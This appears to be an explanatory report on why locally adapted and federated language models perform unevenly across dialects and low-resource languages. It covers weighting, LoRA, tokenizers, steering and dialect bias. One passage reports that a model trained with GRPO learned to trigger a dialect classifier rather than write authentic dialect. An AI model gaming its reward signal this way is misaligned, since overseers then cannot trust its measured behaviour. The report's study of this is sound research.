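# Uneven performance of locally adapted language models across dialects, low-resource languages and underrepresented groups

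## Local data, clients and the ways a language model is adapted

A developer first trains a base language model on a very large, general collection of text. Hospitals, courts, schools and phone makers then adapt it to their own data, because a discharge summary or a tenancy ruling looks little like the average web page. The adapted model can work well on average but badly for some participants or groups of speakers, especially those who supplied little data.

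Suppose ten hospitals train one model together to sort patient notes by diagnosis. Nine of them hold 30,000 records each and the tenth holds 200. Average accuracy is 90%, but accuracy at the tenth hospital is 30%. How much the tenth hospital affects the average depends on whether hospitals or records are weighted equally. If hospitals are, the tenth has a weight of one in ten, so the other nine must average nearly 97%. If records are, it has a weight of 200 in 270,200, so accuracy there could drop from 30% to zero and the average would fall by about 0.02 percentage points.

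In *When More Parameters Hurt*, Naseer and Shoaib (2026) deliberately split 120,000 news articles unevenly among ten simulated participants, so that the largest held 34,742 and the smallest 118. They then trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort the articles by topic. Accuracy averaged 80.8% across participants but was only 30.7% for the worst-off. They used a single random split, so the size of this gap is only a rough estimate. With a milder split of the same articles, accuracy averaged 93.6% and was 92.3% for the worst-off, which suggests that the uneven split caused the gap.

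### How local data differ

A client is a participant that holds its own data and receives a model. It can be a hospital, a court, a school, a phone or a single user. A client's local distribution is the mix of languages, dialects, subjects and labels in its data. When that mix differs from client to client, the data are called heterogeneous, or "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed).

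*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey, treats the data of client $i$ as pairs of an input $x$ and a correct output $y$ from a distribution $P_i(x, y)$, and separates five ways in which clients can differ. With examples from text, they are:

- **Different inputs.** Patients at two clinics describe the same chest pain in different dialects.
- **Different label frequencies.** A cancer centre files many notes under diagnoses that a village practice meets once a year.
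- **Same label, different inputs.** Two courts reach the same holding and write it up in quite different forms.
- **Same input, different correct label.** In the British Parliament, to table a motion is to bring it up for debate; in the US Congress it is to set the motion aside.
- **Different amounts of data.**

One model can in principle learn to serve everyone if the right answer to a given input is the same everywhere. But when the same words need different answers in different places, a model that receives only the words must be wrong somewhere, and the survey concludes that some personalisation may be essential.

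Most experiments create heterogeneity artificially, and nearly always of the label kind. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, set out the recipe that later work follows. For each client they draw a vector of label shares $q$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of shares that sum to one:

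$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

Here $p$ is the label mix of the whole data set and $\alpha$ is a positive number the experimenter chooses. When $\alpha$ is very large, every client gets the overall mix. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, each client gets only a single label. Hsu and colleagues divided 50,000 small photographs among 100 clients this way. With five clients taking part in each round of training, accuracy fell to around 35% under the most skewed splits, compared with 86% for a model trained on the pooled photographs.

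Naseer and Shoaib found their large gap at $\alpha = 0.1$ and their small one at 0.5. In their split, a low $\alpha$ also made the clients very unequal in size, so their result mixes two kinds of heterogeneity. Researchers also disagree on what counts as extreme. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses 0.5 to represent severe heterogeneity, but Naseer and Shoaib call that value moderate. Splitting data by label is also awkward for free text, which has no labels to skew. That paper uses the type of mathematics question as the label, so its $\alpha$ does not measure differences in dialect.

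Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026), in *Optimizing Multilingual LLMs via Federated Learning*, tested the effect of language more directly by varying the mix of languages in each client's data. Each of eight clients had 48,960 training examples, at first in a single language and then in more and more languages. As the clients became more mixed, the shared model improved and performed more evenly across languages. A hospital, however, cannot choose its patients' languages. The study also shows that equal amounts of local data do not guarantee equal results. When each client had only one language, the languages with less text in the base model's pretraining still ended with higher error on held-out examples.

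### Dialects and low-resource languages

Traditionally, a dialect is the variety of a language that people speak in one region. The survey *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (2024) extends the term to include national varieties and sociolects, the varieties of social groups. In this broader sense, African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE), the variety used in American newspapers and textbooks, are both dialects of English.

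A low-resource language has little usable digital text or labelled data for training, but the term is loosely defined. *The Zeno's Paradox of \`Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) surveyed 150 papers and found that the label covered four different aspects of "resourcedness". In machine translation, a common threshold is one million parallel documents, mostly single sentences with their translations. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) calls this definition "somewhat arbitrary" because anyone may create new resources at any time.

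The scale that researchers cite most comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). It sorts the world's languages into six classes by the number of labelled data sets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, used as a measure of unlabelled text.

| Class | Name | Data | Examples | Share of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
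| 0 | Left-Behinds | virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | a few labelled data sets | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | much text, less labelled data | Russian, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
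| 5 | Winners | plenty of both | English, Japanese | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

The classes are now six years old, and *BYOL* (2026) replaces them with tiers based on the number of words of web text in a language, from at most 5 million (extreme-low-resource) to more than 100 billion (high-resource). Some papers also use "low-resource" in ways that don't match the classes. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) counts classes 0 to 3 as low-resource, and notes that three of the papers it surveys apply the term to Basque, which is in class 4.

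A worse problem for local adaptation is that the classes rank whole languages. English is in class 5, but a clinic can't tell from that how much African American English (AAE) data was available for a model to learn from. *ABAQUS* (2026), an index of language resources, objects that such classes hide the variation within them, and that "low-resource" means something quite different for Basque than for the Arabic dialects.

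### Fine-tuning, adapters and prompts

The simplest way to adapt a model is to fine-tune it. A client continues training the base model on its own examples, each pairing an input with the desired output, and adjusts all the weights to make those outputs more probable. The client ends up with a full copy of the model. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, one copy takes up about 350 gigabytes.

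Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a much cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. They freeze each weight matrix $W_0$ of the base model and add to it the product of two small trainable matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so their product is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model, including its weaknesses. A square matrix in GPT-3 with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-4 adapter for it holds 98,304. Hu and colleagues reduced the file for one adapted GPT-3 to 35 megabytes, so a hundred adapted versions fit in about 354 gigabytes, where full copies would need 35 terabytes. These smaller sizes make a separate model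 for each school or court affordable. Quality matched or beat full fine-tuning on their benchmarks, which were in English.

A client can also adapt a model without changing its weights, by putting a few worked examples into the prompt. It can also use retrieval, in which software searches the client's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, or memory, in which software stores notes from earlier sessions with a user and supplies them later. These methods suit a client with twenty examples, which are hardly enough for training. They depend entirely on the base model, though, so a retrieved page in a language that the model handles badly will not help much. Hu and colleagues reported in 2021 that fine-tuning GPT-3 gave much better results than putting examples in the prompt, but models have since become far better at using their prompts.

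### One round of federated averaging

Hospitals could usually train a better model by pooling their records, but privacy law often prevents this. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed federated learning as an alternative. Each hospital, or client, keeps its data and sends only model updates to a server, which combines them into one shared model. The paper's algorithm, federated averaging, is still the starting point for most later work.

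1. The server picks the clients for the round, either all of them or a random fraction, and sends each the current weights $w_t$.
2. Each client $k$ goes through its own $n_k$ examples in small batches. After each batch $b$ it moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error on that batch, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ is the error and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It may make several passes.
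3. Each client sends its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$ to the server. The records stay where they are.
4. The server takes an average in which each client counts in proportion to its data, with $n$ the total number of examples:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Then the next round begins from $w_{t+1}$. When clients train LoRA adapters, only the small matrices $A$ and $B$ travel.

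In the ten-hospital example, each large hospital gets a weight of about 0.11 and the small one gets 0.0007. With batches of 32 and a single pass, a large hospital also takes 938 training steps before sending back its update, while the small one takes seven, so the shared model can easily end up fitting the small hospital's data poorly. The algorithm is working as designed. McMahan and colleagues aimed for the lowest average error over all records, and the weighting formula follows from that aim, but the small hospital has too few records to affect the average much.

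Whether averaging weights works can depend on the weights the models started from. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The averaged model was useless when the two had started from different random weights, but clearly better than either when they had started from the same ones. Clients who adapt the same base model also start from the same weights.

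The server can give different clients different models. A personal model is a model or adapter fitted to one client and usually tied to the shared one. In *FedTreeLoRA*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe several current designs: some give each client both a shared adapter and a private one, some average the $A$ matrices and keep each client's $B$ matrix local, and some group similar clients and train an adapter per group. Personal models suit clients whose inputs need different answers, though a client with 200 records may have too little data to fit one. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that a single shared model, by contrast, can serve clients with no data, and that people can check it by hand before release.

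### Equal for clients, equal for people

Client fairness means that the model does about equally well for every client, or at least that worst-client performance, the score of the client for whom it does worst, is as high as possible. Group fairness asks the same for groups of people, such as the speakers of a dialect. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, write the two aims side by side, with $r$ for the expected error of a model $h$:

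$$\min_h \max_{k} r_k(h) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_h \max_{a} r_a(h)$$

The left objective picks the model that does best on its worst client $k$, and the right objective picks the model that does best on its worst group $a$. The two aims are provably fully compatible if each group has at least one client whose data comes only from that group. If most speakers of African American English (AAE) in the federation attend one hospital, giving that hospital more weight or a personalized model reaches them.

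If AAE speakers make up 5% of the patients at each of the ten hospitals, AAE notes remain 5% of the weighted total however the server weights the hospitals. All ten can report identical accuracy while AAE speakers get worse results in every one of them, and a personal model for each hospital would mostly fit the other 95%. Weighting by group inside each client helps here. Papadaki and colleagues use an algorithm in which every client reports its error for each group and the server shifts weight to the group with the highest error. In their tests with 40 clients, a method that trains for the worst-off client matched theirs only when each client held a single group.

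The tests used groups such as clothing categories and combinations of sex and income, and two conditions limit how far the results apply to dialects. Clients must know which group each record belongs to, but medical and court files seldom record a person's dialect. The proof also assumes that a group's data look the same at every client, and AAE may differ too much between Chicago and rural Georgia for that to hold.

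A model can also be fair within each client but unfair across all of them, or the reverse. Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, imagine two banks, one whose customers are 90% women and one whose customers are 90% men. A model that refuses everyone at the first bank and approves everyone at the second treats men and women alike within each bank, but overall it refuses most women. In the reverse case, both banks serve equal numbers of men and women, and the model approves only men at one and only women at the other. The totals are then equal for men and women, so a regulator with only the pooled figures would miss the complete discrimination at each bank.

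A client may be a person with a phone or an institution such as a hospital. The phone's user supplies the data and is also affected by the model's mistakes. A hospital takes part in training and chooses the model, but the mistakes affect its patients. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, reviewed 121 papers on the subject and found that many never specify whether their methods are meant to protect institutions or individuals. Fewer than 10% tested their methods on data from the intended field. Some define fairness as reward in proportion to contribution, so clients that contribute more get a better model. Competing companies might accept this as fair, but it would deliberately give a worse model to the patients of the hospital with 200 records.

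## Dialect gaps in the base model, and training meant to close them

Every client starts with the base model's weaknesses. One is that base models often do worse on a question in African American English (AAE) than on the same question in Standard American English (SAE). Researchers can measure this gap before any local training by asking the model both versions and comparing the scores.

A base model's dialect gap can persist in models built on it. Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, compared text models with speech models built on them. They divided each model's score on dialect by its score on standard Japanese. Speech models tended to have a high ratio when their underlying text models did. Training on dialect data and fine-tuning the component that processes sound each raised the ratio.

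### The same questions in dialect

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on questions in SAE and on the same questions rewritten in six dialects. The questions came from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects). Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammar rules, rewrote the questions but not the answers. For AAE, it turns "She is always studying" into "She always be studying." The table gives accuracy in percent for AAE and for Singaporean English, which had the largest losses on most of the tests.

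| Test | Model | SAE | AAE | Singaporean | AAE, if right in SAE | Singaporean, if right in SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Gemma 2B | 71.3 | 67.7 | 66.5 | 85.9 | 83.3 |
| BoolQ | Mistral 7B | 85.4 | 82.6 | 79.8 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| BoolQ | GPT-4o-mini | 87.7 | 85.8 | 84.6 | 95.0 | 92.3 |
| SciQ | Gemma 2B | 94.3 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 98.2 | 96.4 |
| SciQ | Mistral 7B | 96.6 | 96.1 | 94.7 | 99.1 | 98.0 |
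| SciQ | GPT-4o-mini | 97.7 | 97.0 | 96.1 | 98.8 | 97.4 |
| MMLU | Gemma 2B | 34.1 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 84.4 | 78.4 |
| MMLU | Mistral 7B | 61.3 | 59.5 | 58.5 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | 71.5 | 69.2 | 68.7 | 92.3 | 88.8 |

Pan and colleagues emphasise the two right-hand columns, which cover only the questions that a model answered correctly in SAE. The losses there look much larger, up to about 22 points, but those columns leave out every question that a model got wrong in SAE and right in dialect. Gemma 2B lost 15.6% of its correct MMLU answers when the questions were in AAE, but its overall score did not fall, so it must have gained about as many as it lost. Pure guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, so a model at 34% is probably guessing a lot, and any rewording will change which guesses are right. GPT-4o-mini lost correct answers on about 5.5% of all questions, but its overall score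 fell by 2.3 points.

The net figures are therefore the better guide to how much worse the models do in dialect overall. They are also flawed, because the SAE column covers all the questions and the dialect columns cover only those that the rules changed. This hardly matters for AAE, but for Chicano English the rules changed only 6,772 of 11,672 MMLU questions. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy there seems to drop by 6.1 points to 65.4%. Since it kept 95.2% of its correct answers, its accuracy on those same questions in SAE was at most 68.7% (65.4 divided by 0.952), so the real loss is at most 3.3 points.

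Three grammar rules caused much of the performance loss: using "it" in place of "there" ("It's a bank on the corner"), dropping "is" or "are" before a noun ("She a doctor"), and using "y'all". On the questions where one of these rules applied, that rule alone caused at least 45% of the loss, and 64–85% in AAE, Appalachian and Southern English. Dropping "the" rarely lowered performance. Many of the rules that did lower it occur in several dialects, so Pan and colleagues suggest that training on a few of them could help many speakers.

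But real speakers do more than apply rules. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) introduced ReDial, a set of 1,216 reasoning problems in SAE with AAE versions that AAE speakers wrote. These versions lowered models' accuracy more than inserting AAE features into the SAE problems by rule did. Training on text altered by a few rules would therefore probably leave part of the gap.

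The gap has persisted across several generations of models. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, rebuilt ReDial as a multiple-choice test and gave it to eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. All of them scored lower in AAE. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 fell from 91.1% to 88.0%, Llama 8B from 55.9% to 50.2%, and Qwen 8B from 81.1% to 79.6%. Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. The 27-billion-weight Qwen lost 4.4 points, about three times as much as Qwen 8B.

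Yang also compared AAE with other ways of changing a text, using nine smaller open models. AAE lowered their scores by 3.09 points on average, while random typos, random capitals and translation into other languages lowered them by between 0.04 and 1.23 points. Deleting 15% of the letters at random did less harm than writing the question in AAE, so it is hard to attribute the loss to odd spelling alone.

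### How much the tokenizer explains

Yang mainly wanted to find out where in a model the gap arises. The obvious candidate is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, the words or pieces of words in a fixed vocabulary. Developers derive that vocabulary from a large collection of text, so common words get their own token and rare forms are split into pieces. "Building" may be one token while "buildin'" takes three. AAE tweets needed an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than their SAE versions. The order of the dialects barely changed across seven tokenizers, from GPT-2's and BERT's to GPT-5's.

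To test whether uneven splitting into tokens causes the errors, Yang made nine models read the same problems one character at a time, in both dialects. If it did, the accuracy gap should have shrunk. The gap narrowed in four models and widened in five, with no significant change overall. Evidence from Singaporean English also suggests that splitting is not the cause. Yang found that Singaporean English texts take fewer tokens than their SAE originals, yet Pan and colleagues saw some of the largest losses in this dialect.

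The character test changes only the input to a finished model. All nine models had learned from ordinary tokens, and the uneven splitting could have affected what they learned. To rule that out, someone would have to train two models from scratch with different tokenizers.

Between languages and scripts, the differences in splitting are far larger. Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, measured them with tokenization parity. For a sentence $s_A$ in one language and its translation $s_B$ in another, where $|t(s)|$ is the number of tokens in $s$,

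$$\mathrm{TP} = \frac{|t(s_A)|}{|t(s_B)|}$$

With English as the reference, the tokenizer of mBERT, an older multilingual model, gives German a parity of 1.26 and Kannada 2.19. Kannada speakers therefore need more than twice as many tokens to write the same thing. Their second measure, information parity, compares how predictable the text is to the model:

$$\mathrm{IP} = \frac{-\log p(s_{\text{English}})}{-\log p(s_A)}$$

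A low value means that the model finds the text much harder to predict than its English counterpart.

Kanjirangat and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT and two newer models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.2, and found that which measure correlated with good results depended on the task. Heavy splitting correlated with poor results when the model had to copy an exact answer out of a passage, while information parity was the better predictor for sorting texts by topic. But in dialect identification, heavier splitting correlated with better results in mBERT and Phi-3.5, perhaps because the unusual fragments help identify the dialect. These correlations can't isolate the effect of the tokenizer, because they cover only two or three dozen language varieties, which also differ in script and amount of data.

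The same experiments can help clients choose a base model. In identifying Arabic dialects, a small model pretrained on Arabic had an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Phi-3.5 reached 0.54 with a LoRA adapter, and Llama 3.2 only 0.26.

### What the weights have learned

If the tokenizer is not the main cause, the gap must lie largely in the weights. Yang looked for it in the loss, the quantity that pretraining minimises. For a text $x$ it is the average surprise at each next token:

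$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{u} \log p(x_{u+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_u)$$

All nine base models had a higher loss on the AAE versions of the ReDial problems than on the SAE versions, by about 0.56 nats on average. This means the models gave a typical next token in AAE about 57% of the probability they gave one in SAE ($e^{-0.56} \approx 0.57$).

Yang then compared what a model would learn from each version. Training on a text produces a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each weight should change. Two gradients that point the same way have a cosine similarity of 1, and unrelated ones have a similarity near 0. The gradients for the SAE and AAE versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, lower than the 0.57 for two unrelated SAE problems.

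Yang concludes that dialect is harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard text. This may overstate the result, because the loss scores exact wording, and problems from one benchmark share much of their phrasing and layout, which makes their gradients similar whatever their topic. Deleting 15% of the letters from an SAE problem gave a gradient similarity of 0.36, almost the same as for AAE, so the measure seems to reflect mostly the form of a text. It also does not predict mistakes, since the similarity was about the same for problems that a model solved in both dialects (0.348) as for the others (0.354).

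The result could still matter for federated learning. If it also holds during local fine-tuning, a client with mostly AAE notes would send updates to the server that point in a different direction from other clients' updates, even when its patients have the same illnesses.

The simplest explanation for the higher loss is that training data contain little AAE. Yang did not count it, and counting is hard when the texts carry no dialect labels. British English is easier to count because reference works list its differences from American English. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) collected 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "-ize" and "-ise" spellings. They searched for these in six pretraining collections and 21 data sets for post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions. American forms were the majority in every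 collection and data set. They made up 73–87% of the spellings in the pretraining collections and 76% of all matches in the post-training data.

The tokenizers Nayeem and Rafiei tested also split British words into more tokens, by 13–19% for vocabulary and usually 3–5% for spelling. They then controlled for this by comparing only pairs of sentences with equal token counts. All ten models still had a higher loss on the British sentence. The gap was larger after post-training in each of the five model families. This agrees with Yang's character test, using a different method that leaves the tokenizer unchanged.

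Models default to American English in their writing. When asked general-knowledge questions in neutral English, GPT-4o gave answers that leaned American 79% of the time. An explicit request for British English reduced this to 45%. The same request only reduced it from 74% to 70% for StableLM, a small model from a British company whose tokenizer splits every word on the list exactly as GPT-4's does. British users probably lose little from this, and Nayeem and Rafiei measured no drop in accuracy. But dialects that people seldom write down are unlikely to fare better than British English, a national standard with a vast printed literature.

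### Reward models

Developers often use a reward model in post-training. It scores the main model's answers, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model that penalised dialect could undo whatever the main model had learned about it. Yang gave ten reward models each ReDial problem together with its correct answer, once in SAE and once in AAE, and subtracted the scores:

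$$\Delta r = r(x^{\text{SAE}}, y) - r(x^{\text{AAE}}, y)$$

AAE did not consistently score lower than SAE. SAE scored higher on programming problems (+0.43), while AAE scored slightly higher on logic (−0.08) and planning (−0.14). In mathematics the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. All the differences were small compared with the spread of scores. Single words that occur only in the AAE texts scored higher than those only in the SAE texts.

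This set-up changes the dialect of the problem $x$ but keeps the answer $y$ the same, so it does not show whether reward models push a chatbot away from AAE. Training commonly compares several answers to the same prompt, so a bonus or penalty that depends only on the prompt cancels out. Testing whether reward models discourage AAE would require scoring the same answer written in both dialects.

Yang concludes that the dialect gap builds up at every stage of a model's development. The experiments show a difference at every stage, but because Yang trained no models, they don't show that the differences add up or which of them causes the wrong answers. The work on losses and gradients used open models with at most 12 billion weights, and Yang lacked the resources to repeat every experiment with different random seeds. Of the large commercial systems, Yang tested only two versions of GPT-5.5,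 and only for accuracy.

### Understanding a dialect and writing it

So far the question has been whether a model understands dialect. A model may also have to write it, for instance when it continues a user's message or drafts a leaflet for a community clinic. Being good at one does not make it good at the other, and the probabilities show why. Take a message with an SAE version $x_S$ and an AAE version $x_A$. A model understands AAE as well as SAE if it gives the right answer about the same probability either way:

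$$p(\text{answer} \mid x_A) \approx p(\text{answer} \mid x_S)$$

To carry on in AAE, it must rank the AAE continuation $y_A$ above the SAE one:

$$p(y_A \mid x_A) > p(y_S \mid x_A)$$

A model can always meet the first condition and still never meet the second. Training on questions with short answers improves the first but doesn't affect the second. If nearly all the example answers in post-training are in standard English, the model also learns to answer in standard English however the user writes.

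*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests the second condition in six open models, using tweets by AAE speakers. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole test, SAE continuations were easier for all six to predict, even after an AAE opening. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered the strongest preference for SAE. The paper cites earlier research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to choose for themselves when a model uses AAE.

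A model's understanding of a dialect can even get worse as its production improves. In *Make Every Letter Count* (2025), Litschko, Blaschke and colleagues tested nine models on 100,000 pairs of German and Bavarian words. Adding sentences showing how a word is used made the models better at translating it but worse at recognising its variants. Bavarian has no standard spelling, which complicates such tests. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) tests whether models can produce the Mainz dialect word that matches a Standard German definition. It accepts only an exact match, so the right word in another plausible spelling would be marked wrong.

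### Continued pretraining on regional English

One remedy is to train models on the missing text. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of three small open models on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from many regions. The ​text covered 18 varieties, including Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican English. They then fine-tuned one branch of the models on example answers in standard English, and the other on versions of those answers that Multi-VALUE had converted to Australian, Indian or Northern British English.

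The gains in understanding depended on the model. One of the tests was VALUE, a set of language tasks rewritten in AAE, which none of the training targeted directly. In the branch with standard answers, Qwen3-8B rose from 56.1% to 65.6%, Llama-3.1-8B stayed near 43%, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 52.8% to 43.7%. The continued pretraining used only twenty million tokens, a tiny amount by pretraining standards, but it lowered Qwen's score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, from 70.0% to 55.9%. The score recovered only after a further round of training.

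That further round was alignment, which trains a model towards preferred answers. Painter and colleagues compared three methods:

- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation) takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one, here the dialect version, more probable than the other.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) has the model write four answers to each prompt, scores them, and makes those above the group's average more probable.
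- **GSPO** (group sequence policy optimisation) does the same but adjusts each answer as a whole, where GRPO adjusts it token by token.

GRPO and GSPO need a score for dialect. Painter and colleagues trained a classifier to detect 135 grammatical and lexical features, and combined its output with two measures of whether the answer kept its meaning:

$$R = 0.8\,\phi_{\text{dialect}} + 0.1\,\phi_{\text{COMET}} + 0.1\,\phi_{\text{cosine}}$$

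Alignment had little consistent effect on dialect benchmark scores, but it changed how the models wrote. Painter and colleagues asked two people familiar with each variety to compare answers from Llama. Excluding ties, the judges found the model with dialect fine-tuning more dialectal than the ordinary one in 84% of comparisons for Indian English, 87% for Northern British English and 48%, about chance, for Australian English.

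GRPO raised the classifier's score the most, but the judges rated its answers the least dialectal of the three methods and saw no clear improvement over plain dialect fine-tuning. Evidently the model had learned to trigger the classifier rather than to sound like a speaker. The classifier's features come from an atlas that records which constructions occur in which varieties, but not when people use them.

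Some of the results read like caricature. A model trained for Northern British English wrote of decisions that "align with me core values", and one trained for Indian English wrote "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating". The judges chose which answer was more dialectal, and a clumsy imitation can win on that basis. Their agreement was modest, and the study used only 25 prompts. It does not show that speakers of these varieties would want such answers.

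### Steering the model's activations

A second remedy leaves the weights alone. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, the activations. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes a way to push these towards AAE while the model runs:

1. The researchers feed the model 7,000 pairs of AAE and SAE texts and record the activations at each layer $l$.
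2. They subtract the SAE activations from the AAE ones, average the differences and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction $\hat{v}_l$ that points from SAE to AAE.
3. To find the layers that matter, they scramble the AAE words in the input, restore the original activations at one place at a time, and see how far the model's preference returns to AAE. They keep the four layers with the strongest effect and give each a weight $w_l$ in proportion to it.
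4. When the model is in use, they add the direction to the activations $h$ at those four layers, with a strength $\beta$ that they chose on separate data:

$$h' = h + \beta\, w_l\, \hat{v}_l$$

The main test gives a model an AAE opening and two possible continuations, one in AAE and one in SAE. Steering raised the share of AAE choices by 18 to 24 points in all six models, for example from 39.3% to 58.3% in Phi-4. LoRA adapters trained on AAE continuations raised it by 6 to 12 points, and prompting also did worse than steering. After an SAE opening, steering changed the share of SAE choices by no more than three points. In one of the six models, Phi-3, steering increased perplexity on SAE text by 19%, meaning the model became worse at predicting that text.

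Three native speakers of AAE compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 openings without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered version in 10%. They also flagged 5% of the steered versions as exaggerated, compared with 35% of the unsteered ones, whereas DiaLLM might have suggested the opposite. All three raters belonged to the research team, so an outside panel would be more convincing.

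Even after steering, the models chose the AAE continuation only 50–66% of the time. They gave the AAE and standard English versions of a tweet the same mood label in 63–86% of cases, up from 51–80%. Scores on general tests of knowledge and arithmetic changed by at most 2.5 points, but the researchers did not report accuracy on questions in AAE, so we don't know whether steering would recover any of Yang's three points. The method also requires access to the activations, which a client that rents a closed model over the internet doesn't have.

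### Equal ratings for the same message

Besides giving wrong answers or unwanted corrections, a model may discriminate against people for their dialect, for example when ranking job applicants. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 350 texts in seven dialects, such as Bavarian and Low German, with Standard German versions of each. The models had to match the writers with adjectives and then make decisions about them, such as which one should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. All ten linked dialect with negative traits and showed the same stereotypes in their decisions.

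AIhub's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) reports that the bias persisted when researchers compared dialect with Standard German full of artificial errors, and that larger models in a family were more biased than smaller ones. The bias also grew when the prompt stated that someone writes in dialect. A clinic that adds "the patient speaks Bavarian" to a prompt to get a better reading of the notes might worsen the model's judgement of the patient.

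Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tried to remove this kind of bias through training. They had models rate 2,019 AAE tweets and their SAE versions from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The models rated the SAE versions more favorably. The difference grew when a model saw both versions at once, as it would when ranking applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size (the mean difference in ratings divided by its standard deviation) rose by about half.

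To close the gap, Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with a LoRA adapter to give both versions of a tweet the same rating, using the rating the model had given the SAE version as the target. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for half of the traits and grew for several others. It is unclear which traits improved, because the paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation as improved, while its results list them as worsened. When the model was given both versions together, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

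The training ratings all came from tweets shown one at a time, so the adapter was never trained on side-by-side comparisons, where bias is greatest. Training on pairs shown together would be the natural next step. Telling the model to be fair sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, including on side-by-side ratings, but the results varied with the wording of the instruction and between runs.

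## Averaging updates from unequal clients

Federated averaging can widen the gaps that clients inherit from the base model, because it gives more weight to clients with more data.

### Two clients and one average

Suppose a city hospital holds 95% of the records in a federation and a rural clinic holds 5%. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the model have a single adjustable weight $w$. The hospital's data fit best at $w = 0$ and the clinic's at $w = d$. If each client's excess loss is the square of the distance from its own best value, training minimises

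$$0.95\,w^2 + 0.05\,(w-d)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.95w = 0.05(d-w)$, so $w = 0.05d$. The model ends up $0.05d$ away from the hospital's best value and $0.95d$ away from the clinic's. The hospital's excess loss is $0.0025d^2$ and the clinic's is $0.9025d^2$, which is 361 times as large.

With equal weights, the model would end up at $0.5d$ and both clients would have an excess loss of $0.25d^2$. The clinic's excess loss would fall by almost three quarters, but the hospital's would rise a hundredfold, and the average over all records would be about five times higher. Equal weighting is therefore the worse choice if the only goal is to minimize the average loss per record.

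The distance $d$ matters as much as the averaging weights. If both clients need the same parameters, $d$ is zero and averaging harms neither, however small the clinic is. The factor of 361 is only an illustration, because real models have millions of parameters and their losses are not exact squares.

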